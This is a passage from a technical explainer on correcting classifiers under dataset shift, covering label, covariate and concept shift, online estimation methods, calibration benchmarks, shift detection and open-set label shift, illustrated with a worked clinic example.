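In small samples, the intervals are wide enough to keep coverage at 90% or above even though the label shift assumption is violated. As the sample grows, they narrow around the wrong weights, and coverage falls below 90%. Wide intervals also make the prediction sets larger. When label shift held and the sample size was 50, the sets contained 1.87 classes on average, compared with 1.62 with the true weights.

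### When the frequencies keep changing

So far, we have assumed that the target's class frequencies are fixed. In an outbreak they change every day, so a clinic has to decide how many days of data to combine. A longer window contains more patients, but its average frequencies reflect the middle of the window rather than today.

Suppose the clinic gives the two-score test to 100 patients a day, about 20% of whom are sick. The table shows the typical error of today's estimate, in percentage points, if the share of sick patients rises steadily. This error combines lag and sampling error, and the table assumes that the test's error rates are known.

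| Window | Sampling error alone | Total error, rising 1 point a day | Total error, rising 0.1 points a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| 4 days | 2.7 | 3.1 | 2.7 |
| 18 days | 1.3 | 8.6 | 1.5 |
| 30 days | 1.0 | 14.5 | 1.8 |

The best window is 4 days for the fast rise and 18 days for the slow one. In general, if the frequencies change ten times as slowly, the best window is about 4.6 times as long and the error is less than half as large. But a clinic doesn't know in advance how fast the frequencies will change, and the speed may vary.

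### Learning from one case at a time

Online methods update the correction after each case or small batch. *Online Adaptation to Label Distribution Shift* (2021) shows how to do this without target labels. The BBSE formula can be applied even to a single patient. On the two-score test, a high score gives an estimated share of sick people of (1 − 0.10)/0.80 = 112.5%, and a low score gives (0 − 0.10)/0.80 = −12.5%. Neither is a possible frequency, but if 26% of patients get the high score, the estimates average to exactly 20%.

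The same idea gives an unbiased estimate of a decision rule's error rate. Labelled source data show how often the rule is wrong for each class, and under label shift these rates also hold for the target. Multiplying each rate by the estimated frequency of its class and adding the results gives the estimated target error rate. The method keeps the classifier fixed and, after each update, slightly changes the weights on its outputs to reduce this estimated error. The step size plays the role of the window, because large steps follow changes quickly but also follow noise.

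Theorists judge such methods by their regret, the total extra loss compared with a competitor who has more information. When frequencies keep changing, a useful competitor is one who makes the best choice at every moment, and regret against it is known as dynamic regret. *Adapting to Online Label Shift with Provable Guarantees* (2022) proves that its method, ATLAS, has a dynamic regret of at most the order of

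V^(1/3) · T^(2/3)

after T rounds, where V is the total amount by which the class frequencies have moved. ATLAS runs several learners with different step sizes and shifts its trust towards those with the lowest estimated loss, so it doesn't need to know V.

The exponents follow from the window calculation. With the best window, the error grows with the cube root of the speed of change, V/T. Adding up an error of (V/T)^(1/3) over T rounds gives V^(1/3)T^(2/3). If the total movement stays the same while the stream becomes eight times as long, the regret per round halves. If the frequencies move at a constant speed, V grows in proportion to T and the regret per round does not shrink.

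A second version, ATLAS-ADA, uses hints about what will come next, such as a recurring pattern, and has a smaller bound when the hints are good. Both bounds hold on average over the randomness in the data, so performance on a single stream can be worse.

Baby, Garg and colleagues (2023) treat the task as regression in *Online Label Shift*. Each new case or batch gives a noisy estimate of the current frequencies, and a regression algorithm uses these estimates to track the true frequencies as they change. Their method achieves the best possible rate of dynamic regret, again without advance knowledge of how much the frequencies will change. In simulated and real data streams, it often improved accuracy by 1 to 3 percentage points. All these methods make the same assumptions as BBSE. If the error rates within the classes also change, the single-case estimates no longer average to the true frequencies.

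### Recent online methods

*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) adapts EM to streams. The online version keeps a running average of the corrected posteriors and updates it with each new case, rather than going through all the target cases in every round, so the computation per update depends only on the number of classes. The average also includes imaginary cases from a Dirichlet prior. Hu and Barria adjust the number of imaginary cases for each class as the estimates change, whereas an earlier method, MAPLS, used the same number for every class.

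The experiments used networks trained on versions of CIFAR-100 and ImageNet in which some classes were much rarer than others. The target frequencies were either the training frequencies reassigned to different classes or a random draw from a Dirichlet distribution. Error was measured by Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true frequencies. Compared with the best earlier methods, the largest reductions in error were 40% for the version that uses all the data at once and 12% for the online version. Both versions give a single best estimate, without the intervals of a full Bayesian analysis. A prior that the method fits to the target data also adds less independent information than one based on past outbreaks or other hospitals.

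*Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (Alsulaimawi, 2026) presents OBIL, a method for two classes. OBIL converts the network's probabilities into likelihood ratios, which label shift leaves unchanged, and then moves only the decision threshold. To estimate the current class frequencies, it treats its own confident predictions as true labels. Its regret bound is of order √(T log T), which grows more slowly than the ATLAS bound for a fast-changing stream. But the proof needs stronger assumptions, namely that the frequencies change smoothly and that few cases lie close to the decision boundary.

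In tests on standard imbalanced data sets and medical data with simulated shifts, OBIL had a higher F1 score than existing methods when the frequencies differed greatly from those in training. F1 combines the share of sick people a classifier finds with the share of its positive predictions that are right. It measures only the classifier's yes-or-no decisions, so a classifier can have a good score even if its probabilities are inaccurate.

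OBIL has two weak points. First, a "Bregman-calibrated" training loss is lowest when the network outputs the true posteriors, but the trained network may not output them. Cross-entropy is such a loss, and networks trained with it are often overconfident. Second, counting confident predictions can keep a wrong estimate in place, as with CDE-Iterate, which stays at 26% on the two-score test. The single-case BBSE estimates avoid this second problem because they subtract the expected false positives. The OBIL paper gives conditions under which its updates converge, but a clinic would have to check them for its own classifier.

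## Why are covariate shift and concept shift harder to correct?

EM, BBSE and their online versions all assume label shift. Under a different assumption, the same unlabelled data give a different answer. Suppose again that half the source patients are sick and that 26% of target patients score 0.9 on the two-score test.

- If label shift holds, sick and healthy people get each score as often as before. Then 20% of the target patients are sick, and a high score means a 69% chance of being sick.
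- If covariate shift holds, each score means the same as before, so 90% of high scorers and 10% of low scorers are sick. The total is 0.26 × 0.9 + 0.74 × 0.1, or 30.8%.
- If the concept can change freely, the shares a and b of sick people among high and low scorers can be anything between 0 and 1. The total, 0.26a + 0.74b, can then be anything from 0% to 100%.

Every assumption fits the unlabelled data, as with Tasche's mortgage portfolio, so a larger sample would not help a clinic choose between them. The table below compares the three shifts for k classes.

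| | Label shift | Covariate shift | Concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stays fixed | Features within each class | Class probabilities given the features | Neither of these |
| What is unknown | k − 1 class frequencies | The ratio q(x)/p(x) for every x | The new posterior for every x |
| What unlabelled target data reveal | The class frequencies, if the classifier distinguishes the classes | The ratio, where source and target overlap | Only how the features have changed |
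| The ideal source classifier | Needs reweighting | Is still correct | May be wrong everywhere |

### Covariate shift and the density ratio

A classifier that outputs the true source posterior needs no correction under covariate shift. But real classifiers only approximate it, and may do so poorly for target cases. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that learning from finite data may favour a simple function that fits well where source cases are common but not where target cases are. For example, a straight line may describe how risk rises with age between 30 and 60 but be badly wrong at 80, even though the risk at each age has not changed.

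Covariate shift can also break calibration. A calibrated classifier is right on average about the people who share a score, and covariate shift can change who those people are. Suppose half of the high scorers in the source are under 60, and 84% of them are sick. The other half are older, and 96% of them are sick, which gives the average of 90%. If 80% of the high scorers in the target are under 60, only 86.4% of the target's high scorers are sick. The figure of 30.8% above is therefore correct only if people with the same score have the same risk, or if the mix of people within each score stays the same. The correction for label shift requires neither condition, as shown earlier.

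The standard repair is to weight each source case by the density ratio r(x) = q(x)/p(x), which is how much more common its features are in the target. Covariate shift means that q(x,y) = q(x)p(y|x) = r(x)p(x,y). For any quantity g, such as a classifier's loss, it follows that

average of g(x,y) over the target = average of r(x)g(x,y) over the source.

Among the high scorers, the ratio is 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for people under 60 and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for older people. Weighted by these ratios, the share of sick people is 0.5 × 1.6 × 0.84 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.96 = 86.4%, which is correct. The calculation uses no target labels. In principle, a developer can use these weights to retrain a classifier, recalibrate it or estimate its calibration error on the target.

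The ratio is hard to estimate. With 20 yes-or-no symptoms there are more than a million combinations, each with its own ratio, while label shift with two classes has one unknown number. The source must also contain every kind of case that occurs in the target, whereas under label shift it only needs to contain every class. If nobody in the source is over 60, the ratio for older people is infinite and no weighting of the source cases can show their risk.

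Even when source and target overlap, a few cases may carry most of the weight. Suppose a patient's record contains 20 independent, normally distributed measurements, and the mean of each shifts by half a standard deviation. The usual formula for effective sample size divides the number of cases by their average squared weight. By this formula, 10,000 weighted source cases are worth about 67 unweighted ones. In the cough outbreak, where illness became ten times as common, 10,000 source cases weighted by class are worth about 5,500, and adding more symptoms would not change that.

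Moreo describes two calibration methods that use density ratios, CPCS and TransCal. CPCS minimizes an upper bound on the target calibration error, and TransCal minimizes a weighted estimate of that error. CPCS estimates the ratio by training a second classifier to distinguish target cases from source cases. If there are equal numbers of each, and this classifier gives a case probability t of coming from the target, the case's weight is the ratio t/(1 − t). A probability of 0.9 gives a weight of 9, and 0.99 gives 99. The correction therefore depends on the second classifier's calibration, because overconfidence can make the weights wrong by a large factor.

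Correction can leave much of the calibration error in place under covariate shift. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) tested several calibration methods under this kind of shift, including on a small network transferred to MNIST from other images of digits. The network's class-wise calibration error was 5.41% without correction, 5.18% with temperature scaling and 4.92% with TransCal. The paper's own method reduced it to 1.66%, about ten times the 0.16% of the oracle, an ideal case included for comparison.

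### Concept shift requires labels

Under concept shift, we can estimate how common each combination of features is from unlabelled target cases. But the joint distribution is q(x)q(y|x), and if nothing restricts q(y|x), every possible posterior is compatible with the same unlabelled data. For example, a clinic would see fewer coughs if a new strain of a virus rarely caused them, or if the old strain became less common.

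Assumptions about how the concept changes can make the problem easier but may not remove the need for labels. Schölkopf and colleagues consider a restricted case in which the effect equals a function of the cause plus random noise. The function changes, but the distributions of the cause and the noise stay the same. Their solution still learns the new function from labelled target pairs and uses the source data only for what has stayed the same.

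More source data cannot replace those labels. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) includes a toy simulation of the most general kind of shift. The excess risk (the additional loss compared with the best possible predictor) stayed at about 0.34 regardless of the amount of source data.

The two-score test needs only a modest number of labels. If 69% of high scorers are sick, the clinic can estimate that share to within about 9 percentage points by labelling 100 of them. A classifier with many different scores needs labels across the whole range, and if the concept keeps changing, the clinic has to keep collecting them.

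### Causes and effects as a guide

The unlabelled scores may fit several assumptions, so the choice among them must rest partly on knowledge of how the data arise. Schölkopf and colleagues base the choice on whether the features cause the outcome or the outcome causes the features. The first section explained why label shift is plausible when a classifier predicts a cause from its effects, as in recognizing handwritten digits. When the features cause the outcome, the same argument supports covariate shift, because there is no reason to expect the mechanism that turns features into outcomes to change when the distribution of the features does.

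One example is predicting how cells splice genetic material, cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. Genetic sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing mechanism may be stable across evolution. A model that captures this mechanism could therefore work on a new species. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) restates the principle that one should expect the probability of the output given the input to stay fixed only when the input causes the output.

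The theory can be tested without any shift by using semi-supervised learning, which adds unlabelled cases from the same distribution as the labelled ones. If the features cause the outcome, the distribution of the features contains no information about the mechanism, so the unlabelled cases should not help. If the class causes the features, the feature distribution is a mixture of the distributions for each class, and unlabelled cases can help estimate them. EM relies on this mixture structure to estimate class frequencies.

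Schölkopf and colleagues checked the prediction against published results. On 26 classification data sets, a form of semi-supervised learning did not significantly reduce errors on the three where features cause the class, but it helped on several where the class causes features or a hidden factor affects both. In a separate regression comparison, unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven data sets where the target causes features or a hidden factor affects both (p = 0.016), but usually made little difference on nine where features cause the target (p = 0.65).

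The evidence supports the idea but is limited. A p-value of 0.016 is the lowest this test can give with seven data sets, so the result shows a consistent direction rather than a large effect. The researchers also had to judge which way the causation ran, and many data sets were too unclear to classify.

*Causality for Machine Learning* (2019) notes that classifiers seemed to predict causes from effects more often than the reverse. This makes label shift a reasonable first assumption for many classification tasks. But medical records often mix causes of disease, such as age and smoking, with effects, such as symptoms. If both the patients' ages and the frequency of the disease at each age change, neither label shift nor covariate shift describes the whole record.

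The 2012 argument also assumes that no hidden factor affects both the features and the class. Suppose that 50% of smokers cough and 20% have heart disease, compared with 10% and 5% of non-smokers, and that coughing and heart disease are otherwise unrelated. A clinic records coughs but not smoking. If smokers go from 20% to 60% of its patients, the share who cough rises from 18% to 34% and the share with heart disease from 8% to 14%.

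Neither correction gives the right answer, because the probability of heart disease given a cough and the probability of a cough given heart disease have both changed. Assuming covariate shift, the clinic would estimate that 9% of patients have heart disease. The BBSE formula gives an impossible 131%, because it attributes all the additional coughing to heart disease. Both probabilities can also change when samples are selected according to something that the cause and the effect both influence. Schölkopf and colleagues cite earlier work by Storkey on such cases.

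### Three tasks that stand or fall together

For two classes, predicting a classifier's accuracy on the target is in principle no easier than calibrating its probabilities, so switching to that task doesn't avoid these difficulties. Moreo proves that a perfect method for calibration, quantification or accuracy prediction would also solve the other two tasks.

- Calibration solves quantification, because the average of the calibrated probabilities is the share of positive cases.
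- Calibration also solves accuracy prediction. One calibrates the predicted positives and predicted negatives separately, then averages the probability that each prediction is right.
- Quantification solves calibration. Among all cases with the same score, the share of positives is the correct probability for that score.
- Accuracy prediction solves quantification. The accuracy among predicted positives is the share of them that are truly positive, and the error rate among predicted negatives is the share of them that are truly positive. Weighting the two shares by group size gives the overall share.

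The remaining two proofs combine these steps. The first goes from quantification to calibration to accuracy prediction, and the second goes from accuracy prediction to quantification to calibration.

The two-score test shows why it matters that these perfect methods work on any subset of the target. Under label shift, predictions are right for 69.2% of high scorers and 97.3% of low scorers, so 0.26 × 0.692 + 0.74 × 0.027 = 20% of people are sick. Under covariate shift, predictions are right for 90% of each group, and the same calculation gives 30.8% sick. Overall accuracy is 90% in both cases, so we can't work out how many people are sick from overall accuracy alone.

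Real methods work better on some subsets than on others. If a clinic measured the average scores of sick and healthy people in the whole source and then applied soft BBSE only to the target's high scorers, it would estimate that 112.5% of them are sick. Selecting people by score breaks the label shift assumption, because sick people in the selected group have a different distribution of scores from sick people in the source.

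### Which methods worked under each shift

Moreo then built practical methods by replacing each perfect method assumed in the proofs with an existing one, and compared their results under simulated covariate shift and label shift.

For covariate shift, he used positive and negative reviews from IMDb and Rotten Tomatoes, which cover films, and Yelp, which covers businesses. He trained three language models (BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa) on one collection at a time, the source, and tested them on mixtures of the source and another collection, the target. For each of the 18 combinations of model, source and target, he drew 100 test sets of 250 reviews, gradually changing the mixture from only source reviews to only target reviews. All three collections have equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, so the class frequencies changed only by chance.

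The label shift experiments used ten tabular data sets, such as wine measurements, and four types of classifier. Each combination of data set and classifier had 100 test sets of 250 cases, and the share of positives in each test set was chosen at random between 0% and 100%.

The table compares selected calibration methods. The Brier scores are averages over the 18 combinations, and lower is better. Always answering 50% gives a Brier score of 0.25. The ranks compare 16 methods by calibration error, where 1 is the best.

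| Method | Covariate shift: average Brier score | Label shift: average rank |
|---|---|---|
| Adapted DoC | 0.145 | 9.79 |
| Platt scaling | 0.146 | 9.75 |
| TransCal | 0.150 | 8.80 |
| LaSCal | 0.159 | 7.11 |
| DMCal | 0.161 | 5.77 |
| CPCS | 0.162 | 7.31 |
| EM with BCTS | 0.174 | 5.48 |
| EM | 0.259 | 5.71 |

The methods rank in almost the opposite order in the two columns. Platt scaling, which Moreo fitted on source data without adjusting for the shift, did better under covariate shift than either method designed for it. This is less surprising given that a good source classifier may need little correction under covariate shift, and noisy density ratios can make it worse. TransCal did better than Platt scaling when Yelp was the source, with an average Brier score of 0.119 against 0.125, but worse for the other two sources (0.165 against 0.157).

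DoC (difference of confidences) predicts a classifier's accuracy by learning how changes in its average confidence relate to changes in its accuracy. The version in the table does this separately for different ranges of scores. Another method that did well under covariate shift, with an average Brier score of 0.146, does little more than average the classifier's own probabilities within five ranges and smooth the results.

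EM did worse than always answering 50%. It did worst when Rotten Tomatoes was the source, with Brier scores between 0.43 and 0.51. Assigning every review to the same class with complete certainty would give about 0.50, so EM must have come close to doing that. It treated the change in the reviews as a change in the class frequencies, which had barely changed. BCTS reduced the damage but did not remove it, since it calibrates the classifier only for the source.

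Under label shift, EM with BCTS had the best average rank. The improvement was especially large on a data set in which only 2.1% of the source cases were positive. With logistic regression, the typical gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 37 percentage points with Platt scaling and 10 with EM. When Moreo applied LaSCal before EM, the gap was 49 points. He thinks such failures probably occur because EM needs probabilities calibrated for the source, while LaSCal calibrates them for the target.

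EM also failed under label shift when the classifier was very poor. On a data set where naive Bayes, a simple probabilistic classifier, was right only 30% of the time, the typical gap was 59 points with EM and 28 with CPCS.

DMCal, a new method from the same paper, did nearly as well as EM under label shift. It builds two eight-bin histograms of source scores, one for positive cases and one for negative cases, and finds the mixture of the two that best matches the target scores. The share of positives in each bin of this mixture becomes that bin's calibrated probability, with some smoothing between bins. Moreo considers DMCal versatile because it also had reasonable calibration error under covariate shift.

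The ranking of quantification methods reversed in a similar way. Averaging the classifier's probabilities was the best established method under covariate shift. Under label shift, KDEy had the best average rank of 13 methods (4.09), followed by soft BBSE (4.50) and EM with BCTS (4.59). This matches the two-score test, where averaging the probabilities gives 30.8% and soft BBSE gives 20%.

Of the 13 methods, TransCal estimated class frequencies best under covariate shift but worst under label shift. Its result under covariate shift may be weak evidence of its quality. Because the review collections were balanced, always estimating 50% would have been wrong by only about 2.5 percentage points on average, so any method whose estimates stay close to 50% would score well.

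DoC predicted accuracy more consistently, ranking first under covariate shift and a close second under label shift, behind LEAP, which assumes label shift. Moreo notes that DoC may have had an advantage, because in the label shift experiments he trained it on samples with varying class frequencies. A clinic that doesn't know which kind of shift to expect could not match the training samples to the shift in this way.

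### Corrupted images and newer networks

The review experiments still used readable text, but calibration can deteriorate much more when the inputs degrade. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), an influential early benchmark, tested networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five levels of severity. On both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, accuracy and calibration got worse as the distortion increased, with every method tested.

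Temperature scaling worked well on clean and mildly distorted images, but its calibration error rose sharply on severely distorted ones. On online advertising data with some feature values replaced by random ones, it had a worse Brier score than no recalibration. A single temperature fitted to clean data can't correct the different amounts of overconfidence that different distortions cause.

Ovadia and colleagues call these distortions covariate shift, but density-ratio weighting would help little here because a collection of sharp photographs contains no heavily blurred ones to weight more heavily. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained networks, were the most robust method overall, though they still lost calibration under severe distortion. They require no target data, and they become less confident when the networks' predictions differ. Five networks provided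 most of the benefit.

Newer networks have improved on some of these results. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) trained 420 models on eight tasks with real shifts, including new scanners, different tissue stains and photographs from new places. Models fine-tuned from foundation models (large networks pretrained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated under shift than models trained from scratch. The pretraining caused this improvement, not the models' size.

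For single models, the most effective recalibration was temperature scaling on source images plus about 10% as many photographs of textures, which were unrelated to any of the tasks. This did at least as well as a method designed for shifts. The added images probably make the model less confident in general, which would also explain why calibration on source data often got worse. For ensembles, the added images often did harm, and it was better to calibrate each member on source data alone before averaging.

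In four of the eight tasks, class frequencies changed along with other aspects of the data. Roschewitz and colleagues did not test methods that estimate the new frequencies, such as EM, so their results do not show how much of the error a label-shift correction could have removed.

*Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) also finds that recent vision models stay much better calibrated than older networks on distorted images and under real shifts. Part of the reason may be that the newer models tend to be underconfident on ordinary images. A shift that raises their confidence relative to their accuracy can therefore improve their calibration, but it worsens the calibration of older networks, which are already overconfident.

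Pretraining does not solve the problem for every kind of input. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested foundation models for satellite images with artificial cloud cover. Temperature scaling fitted on clean images barely changed one model's calibration error under severe cloud, which was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the model's final layer with a Gaussian process, a method that can represent uncertainty about unfamiliar inputs, roughly halved its overconfidence under heavy cloud at similar accuracy.

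## How can one tell whether label shift holds, and what happens when it does not?

Causal knowledge can make label shift plausible, but refuting it requires data. The simplest check, which Lipton and colleagues call black-box shift detection, compares a classifier's predictions on held-out source cases with its predictions on target cases. It needs no target labels and works with any standard two-sample test, which calculates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

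If label shift holds and the confusion matrix C is invertible, the prediction rates change if and only if the class frequencies change. This follows from the BBSE equations, b = Cw. If the frequencies are unchanged, every weight is 1, and because C is invertible, no other weights give the same prediction rates. Under label shift, comparing prediction rates therefore tests for the same change as the likelihood-ratio test for EM, but does not require calibrated probabilities.

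Lipton and colleagues tried the test on MNIST by removing some of the 5s from the source data but not from the target data. When they removed none, the test gave false alarms no more often than it should. When they removed half, it detected the change more reliably than a test that compared the images directly, and almost as reliably as an ideal test that compared the true labels. They suggest correcting a classifier only after such a test has found a change, because an unnecessary correction can make the classifier worse.

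A positive result shows that the source and target differ, but it doesn't identify the cause. Any classifier would have the same prediction rates on both if they were identical, and new class frequencies, an older population or a new scanner could each make the rates differ.

A negative result doesn't prove that nothing has changed. In the two-score test, half the source patients are sick, and half of all source patients score 0.9. Suppose the share of sick patients falls to 30%, while the share of healthy patients who score 0.9 rises from 10% to 33%. Half the patients still score 0.9, so the check detects no change.

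### When every result fits

The prediction rates are also weak evidence about whether label shift holds. On the two-score test, 90% of sick people and 10% of healthy people score 0.9, so under label shift any rate of high scores between 10% and 90% matches some share of sick people exactly. A rate of 70%, for example, matches a population that is 75% sick. Only a rate outside this range is evidence against label shift. If 950 of 1,000 patients scored 0.9, the rate would be five standard errors above the 90% maximum, which chance could hardly explain.

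BBSE has the same limitation with any number of classes. When the confusion matrix is invertible, BBSE's equations always have an exact solution, so only negative estimates of the class frequencies can indicate that label shift does not hold.

Label shift can be tested when the classifier's outputs are more detailed. The earlier test with four possible results gives three independent rates, but under label shift only the frequency of disease is unknown, so there may be no frequency that fits all three rates. Suppose that 40% of the target patients are sick, but their disease is milder than in the source. Of these sick patients, 20% get a strong positive result, 40% a weak positive, 34% a weak negative and 6% a strong negative. The table shows the expected results for 1,000 patients and the closest fit under label shift.

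| Result | Sick people, source | Healthy people, both | Target patients | Best fit under label shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong positive | 40% | 2% | 92 | 109 |
| Weak positive | 30% | 28% | 328 | 285 |
| Weak negative | 28% | 30% | 316 | 295 |
| Strong negative | 2% | 40% | 264 | 311 |

The maximum-likelihood estimate is that 23% of patients are sick, but no mixture of the source classes fits the results well, because there are too many weak results and too few strong ones. The chi-square statistic, which sums the squared differences between observed and expected counts, each divided by the expected count, is about 18. If label shift held and the source rates were known exactly, it would exceed 9.2 only 1% of the time. If the clinic recorded only positive and negative results, 42% would be positive, BBSE would estimate that 30% of patients are sick, and the fit would be perfect.

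Lipton and colleagues extend this idea to the features themselves. They weight each labelled source case by the estimated weight of its class, ŵ(y), and check whether the weighted source data resemble the target data. The comparison uses a kernel, a function k(x, x′) that measures how similar two cases are:

D² = average of ŵ(y)ŵ(y′)k(x, x′) over source pairs
+ average of k(x, x′) over target pairs
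− 2 × average of ŵ(y)k(x, x′) over pairs with one case from each.

If label shift holds, D² should be no larger than sampling noise and error in the weights would produce. If the weights are accurate, a much larger value means that no change in class frequencies explains the target data well. Such tests lose power when there are many features, so it helps to apply the kernel to a shorter summary of each case, such as a network's internal features.

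Data can pass this test even when label shift does not hold. Suppose that 40% of target patients are sick, but half of them are at an early stage and have the same features as healthy people. The unlabelled data then look exactly like data from a population in which 20% are sick, however many features the clinic records. For the two-score test, the correction would give low scorers a 2.7% chance of being sick when the true figure is 27%. A test of fit can only detect changes that leave the target data unlike any mixture of the source classes.

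### When prevalence changes the mix of cases

Under label shift, a test's sensitivity and specificity stay the same when a disease becomes more or less common. *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence* (Murad, Lin and colleagues, 2023) checked this in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses, excluding case-control studies because their prevalence is artificial.

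The studies in each meta-analysis were divided into quarters by prevalence. The odds that a test detected a sick person were 1.47 times as high in the highest-prevalence quarter as in the lowest (95% interval 1.37 to 1.58). The odds that it correctly cleared a healthy person were 0.47 times as high (0.44 to 0.51).

One explanation is the spectrum effect, meaning that a test's accuracy depends on how severe or obvious the cases are. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as blood sugar for diabetes. *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* examines what happens when a population's average moves along such a scale while the cut-off stays fixed. As the disease becomes rarer, sensitivity falls and specificity rises, because sick people are closer to the cut-off on average, and so easier to miss, while healthy people are further from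 it. In the paper's example, sensitivity and specificity vary by 30%, and the likelihood ratios, which the label-shift correction assumes are constant, vary by a factor of ten.

The same thing happens when a test moves between hospitals and general practice. A test developed on patients doctors already suspected of having a disease typically has lower sensitivity and higher specificity when used to screen the general population.

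The effect can be large enough to make the correction harmful. Suppose the two-score test moves from a hospital where 50% of patients are sick to a clinic where 20% are. Suppose also that its accuracy changes by the odds ratios that Murad and colleagues found between the highest and lowest quarters. Sensitivity falls from 90% to 86%, and specificity rises from 90% to 95%. About 21% of the clinic's patients score 0.9, so both EM and BBSE estimate that 14% are sick, when 20% are.

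| Score | Uncorrected | Corrected for label shift | True share sick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 90% | 59% | 81% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.8% | 3.6% |

The correction improves the probabilities for low scorers but moves those for high scorers much too far. Averaged over all patients, it roughly doubles the squared error of the probabilities. Using the true prevalence of 20% would raise the corrected high score only to 69%.

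The evidence does not show that changes in prevalence cause changes in accuracy. Murad and colleagues list other possible explanations, including imperfect reference diagnoses and different thresholds for a positive result. If places with more disease used lower thresholds, those places would have higher sensitivity and lower specificity, as observed. A fixed classifier with a fixed threshold would avoid that part of the effect. But a very different prevalence is a reason to suspect a different mix of patients, so label shift is least certain when it implies the largest correction.

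### When the labels mean something different

Two hospitals can label identical patients differently. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping*, Liu, Min and colleagues (2026) studied a classifier that sorts breast tumours by gene activity. It was trained on METABRIC, a collection with six tumour types, but the two target collections follow the PAM50 standard, which has only five. The missing type, claudin-low, made up 9.5% of the training cases.

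Without any correction, the classifier labelled 75 of the 987 tumours in the larger target collection as claudin-low, and all 75 counted as errors because the target labels could not include that class. With EM, the estimated share of claudin-low tumours was still 7.5%. The table shows accuracy with and without EM, and with and without claudin-low as a possible answer.

| Method | TCGA-BRCA (987 tumours) | GSE21653 (266 tumours) |
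|---|---|---|
| No correction | 73.8% | 63.2% |
| EM with six types | 76.0% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low removed, no EM | 79.7% | 68.4% |
| Claudin-low removed, then EM | 80.7% | 74.1% |

Most of the improvement on TCGA-BRCA came from knowing which labels were possible. Liu and colleagues describe this as a change in the evaluation rules rather than an improvement in the classifier. On the smaller collection, where the mix of tumour types differed more from the training data, EM helped as much as removing the impossible label.

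EM's estimate of 7.5% may be right by METABRIC's labelling standard, because the target collections probably contain tumours that would be claudin-low under that standard but have other labels. The classifier labelled as claudin-low 22% of the tumours labelled basal-like in TCGA-BRCA and 44% of those labelled normal-like. If these tumours would also be claudin-low under METABRIC's standard, label shift fails because the basal-like class covers a different set of tumours under each standard. If two collections contained identical tumours and differed only in their labelling rules, their unlabelled data would be identical, so no method could detect the difference from those data.

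Liu and colleagues also tested six rules for detecting missing classes in 720 simulated collections. The best rule, based on ordinary EM, identified the exact set of missing classes in 55% of the collections, counting those where it correctly found none missing. It gave a false alarm in 17 of the 120 collections that had no missing classes. It was almost perfect when nothing else had changed, but much less reliable when the features and class frequencies also shifted. The rule that found the largest share of the missing classes gave false alarms in 87 of the 120 collections that had none.

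Merging two labels can reduce accuracy more than dropping one. In another simulation, omitting claudin-low lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while recording the tumour type luminal B as luminal A lowered it by 12. The researchers recommend taking the list of possible labels from the target's documentation. Developers who know the list before training can also train on only those classes. On TCGA-BRCA, a model trained without the claudin-low cases reached 80.0%, which was not significantly different from the best result in the table.

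### When a new class appears

A new disease causes the opposite problem, because the target contains a class that the classifier has never seen. EM and BBSE must divide its cases among the known classes. Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton (2022), in *Domain Adaptation under Open Set Label Shift*, study what one can still recover if the known classes keep their old feature distributions. The target distribution is then

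q(x) = Σₖ q(k)p(x|k) + q(new)q(x|new),

where the sum runs over the known classes.

Without further assumptions, this equation has too many solutions. The new class could have any feature distribution, so it could even account for the whole target. To find the class frequencies, one needs some features that never occur in the new class. Within that set of features, it must also be possible to tell the known classes apart. Garg and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary but not sufficient, because two different sets of features can both meet it and give different answers. They then give two stronger conditions, either of which is enough:

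- Every known class has some features that occur in no other class, including the new one. If 30% of people with measles have a distinctive rash that nobody else has, and 6% of the target patients have it, then 20% have measles. After doing this for every known class, whatever remains is the new class.
- The new class never looks like any known class, and the known classes' feature distributions are linearly independent. One can then set aside the cases that look like nothing in the source and estimate the known classes from the rest.

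Estimating the frequency of each known class separately works poorly when there are many classes, because the errors add up in the estimate for the new class. The paper's method, PULSE, first estimates only the relative frequencies of the known classes and resamples the source data to match. It then trains a second classifier to separate the new class from all the known ones together.

On CIFAR-10, with some classes left out of the source data, PULSE classified 86.1% of target images correctly, compared with 67.1% for a classifier trained only on the source classes. Its estimate of the new class's share was off by 0.8 percentage points on average. On CIFAR-100 the error was 7.8 points, compared with 29.8 when each class was estimated separately. The researchers created these shifts by splitting existing data sets, so the source classes looked the same in source and target. PULSE also needs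 the classifier's most confident predictions for each class to be almost always right, which a weak medical classifier may not achieve.

### How much reweighting helps when classes look different

In practice, class frequencies and the features within each class often change together. Garg, Erickson and colleagues (2023), in *RLSbench*, cite COVID-19, where the share of positive cases changed at the same time as treatments, the age of infected people and the virus itself. They use the term "relaxed label shift" for cases where class frequencies can change freely but the features within each class change only to a limited extent.

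As with the AI judges, small changes in the error rates cause larger errors in the estimated prevalence when the classifier is weak. If the rates of high scores among sick and healthy people each change by up to 5 percentage points, the estimated prevalence can be wrong by up to 6 points for the two-score test, but by up to 25 points for a test that flags 60% of sick people and 40% of healthy people.

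The benchmark measures how accuracy changes on real data. It combines 14 data sets into 56 source-target pairs, such as tumour images from different hospitals, or product photographs and clip art. For each pair, the researchers kept the natural differences in appearance and resampled the target so that its class frequencies ranged from unchanged to severely shifted. They tested 13 methods for adapting a classifier to new data on the resulting 560 combinations.

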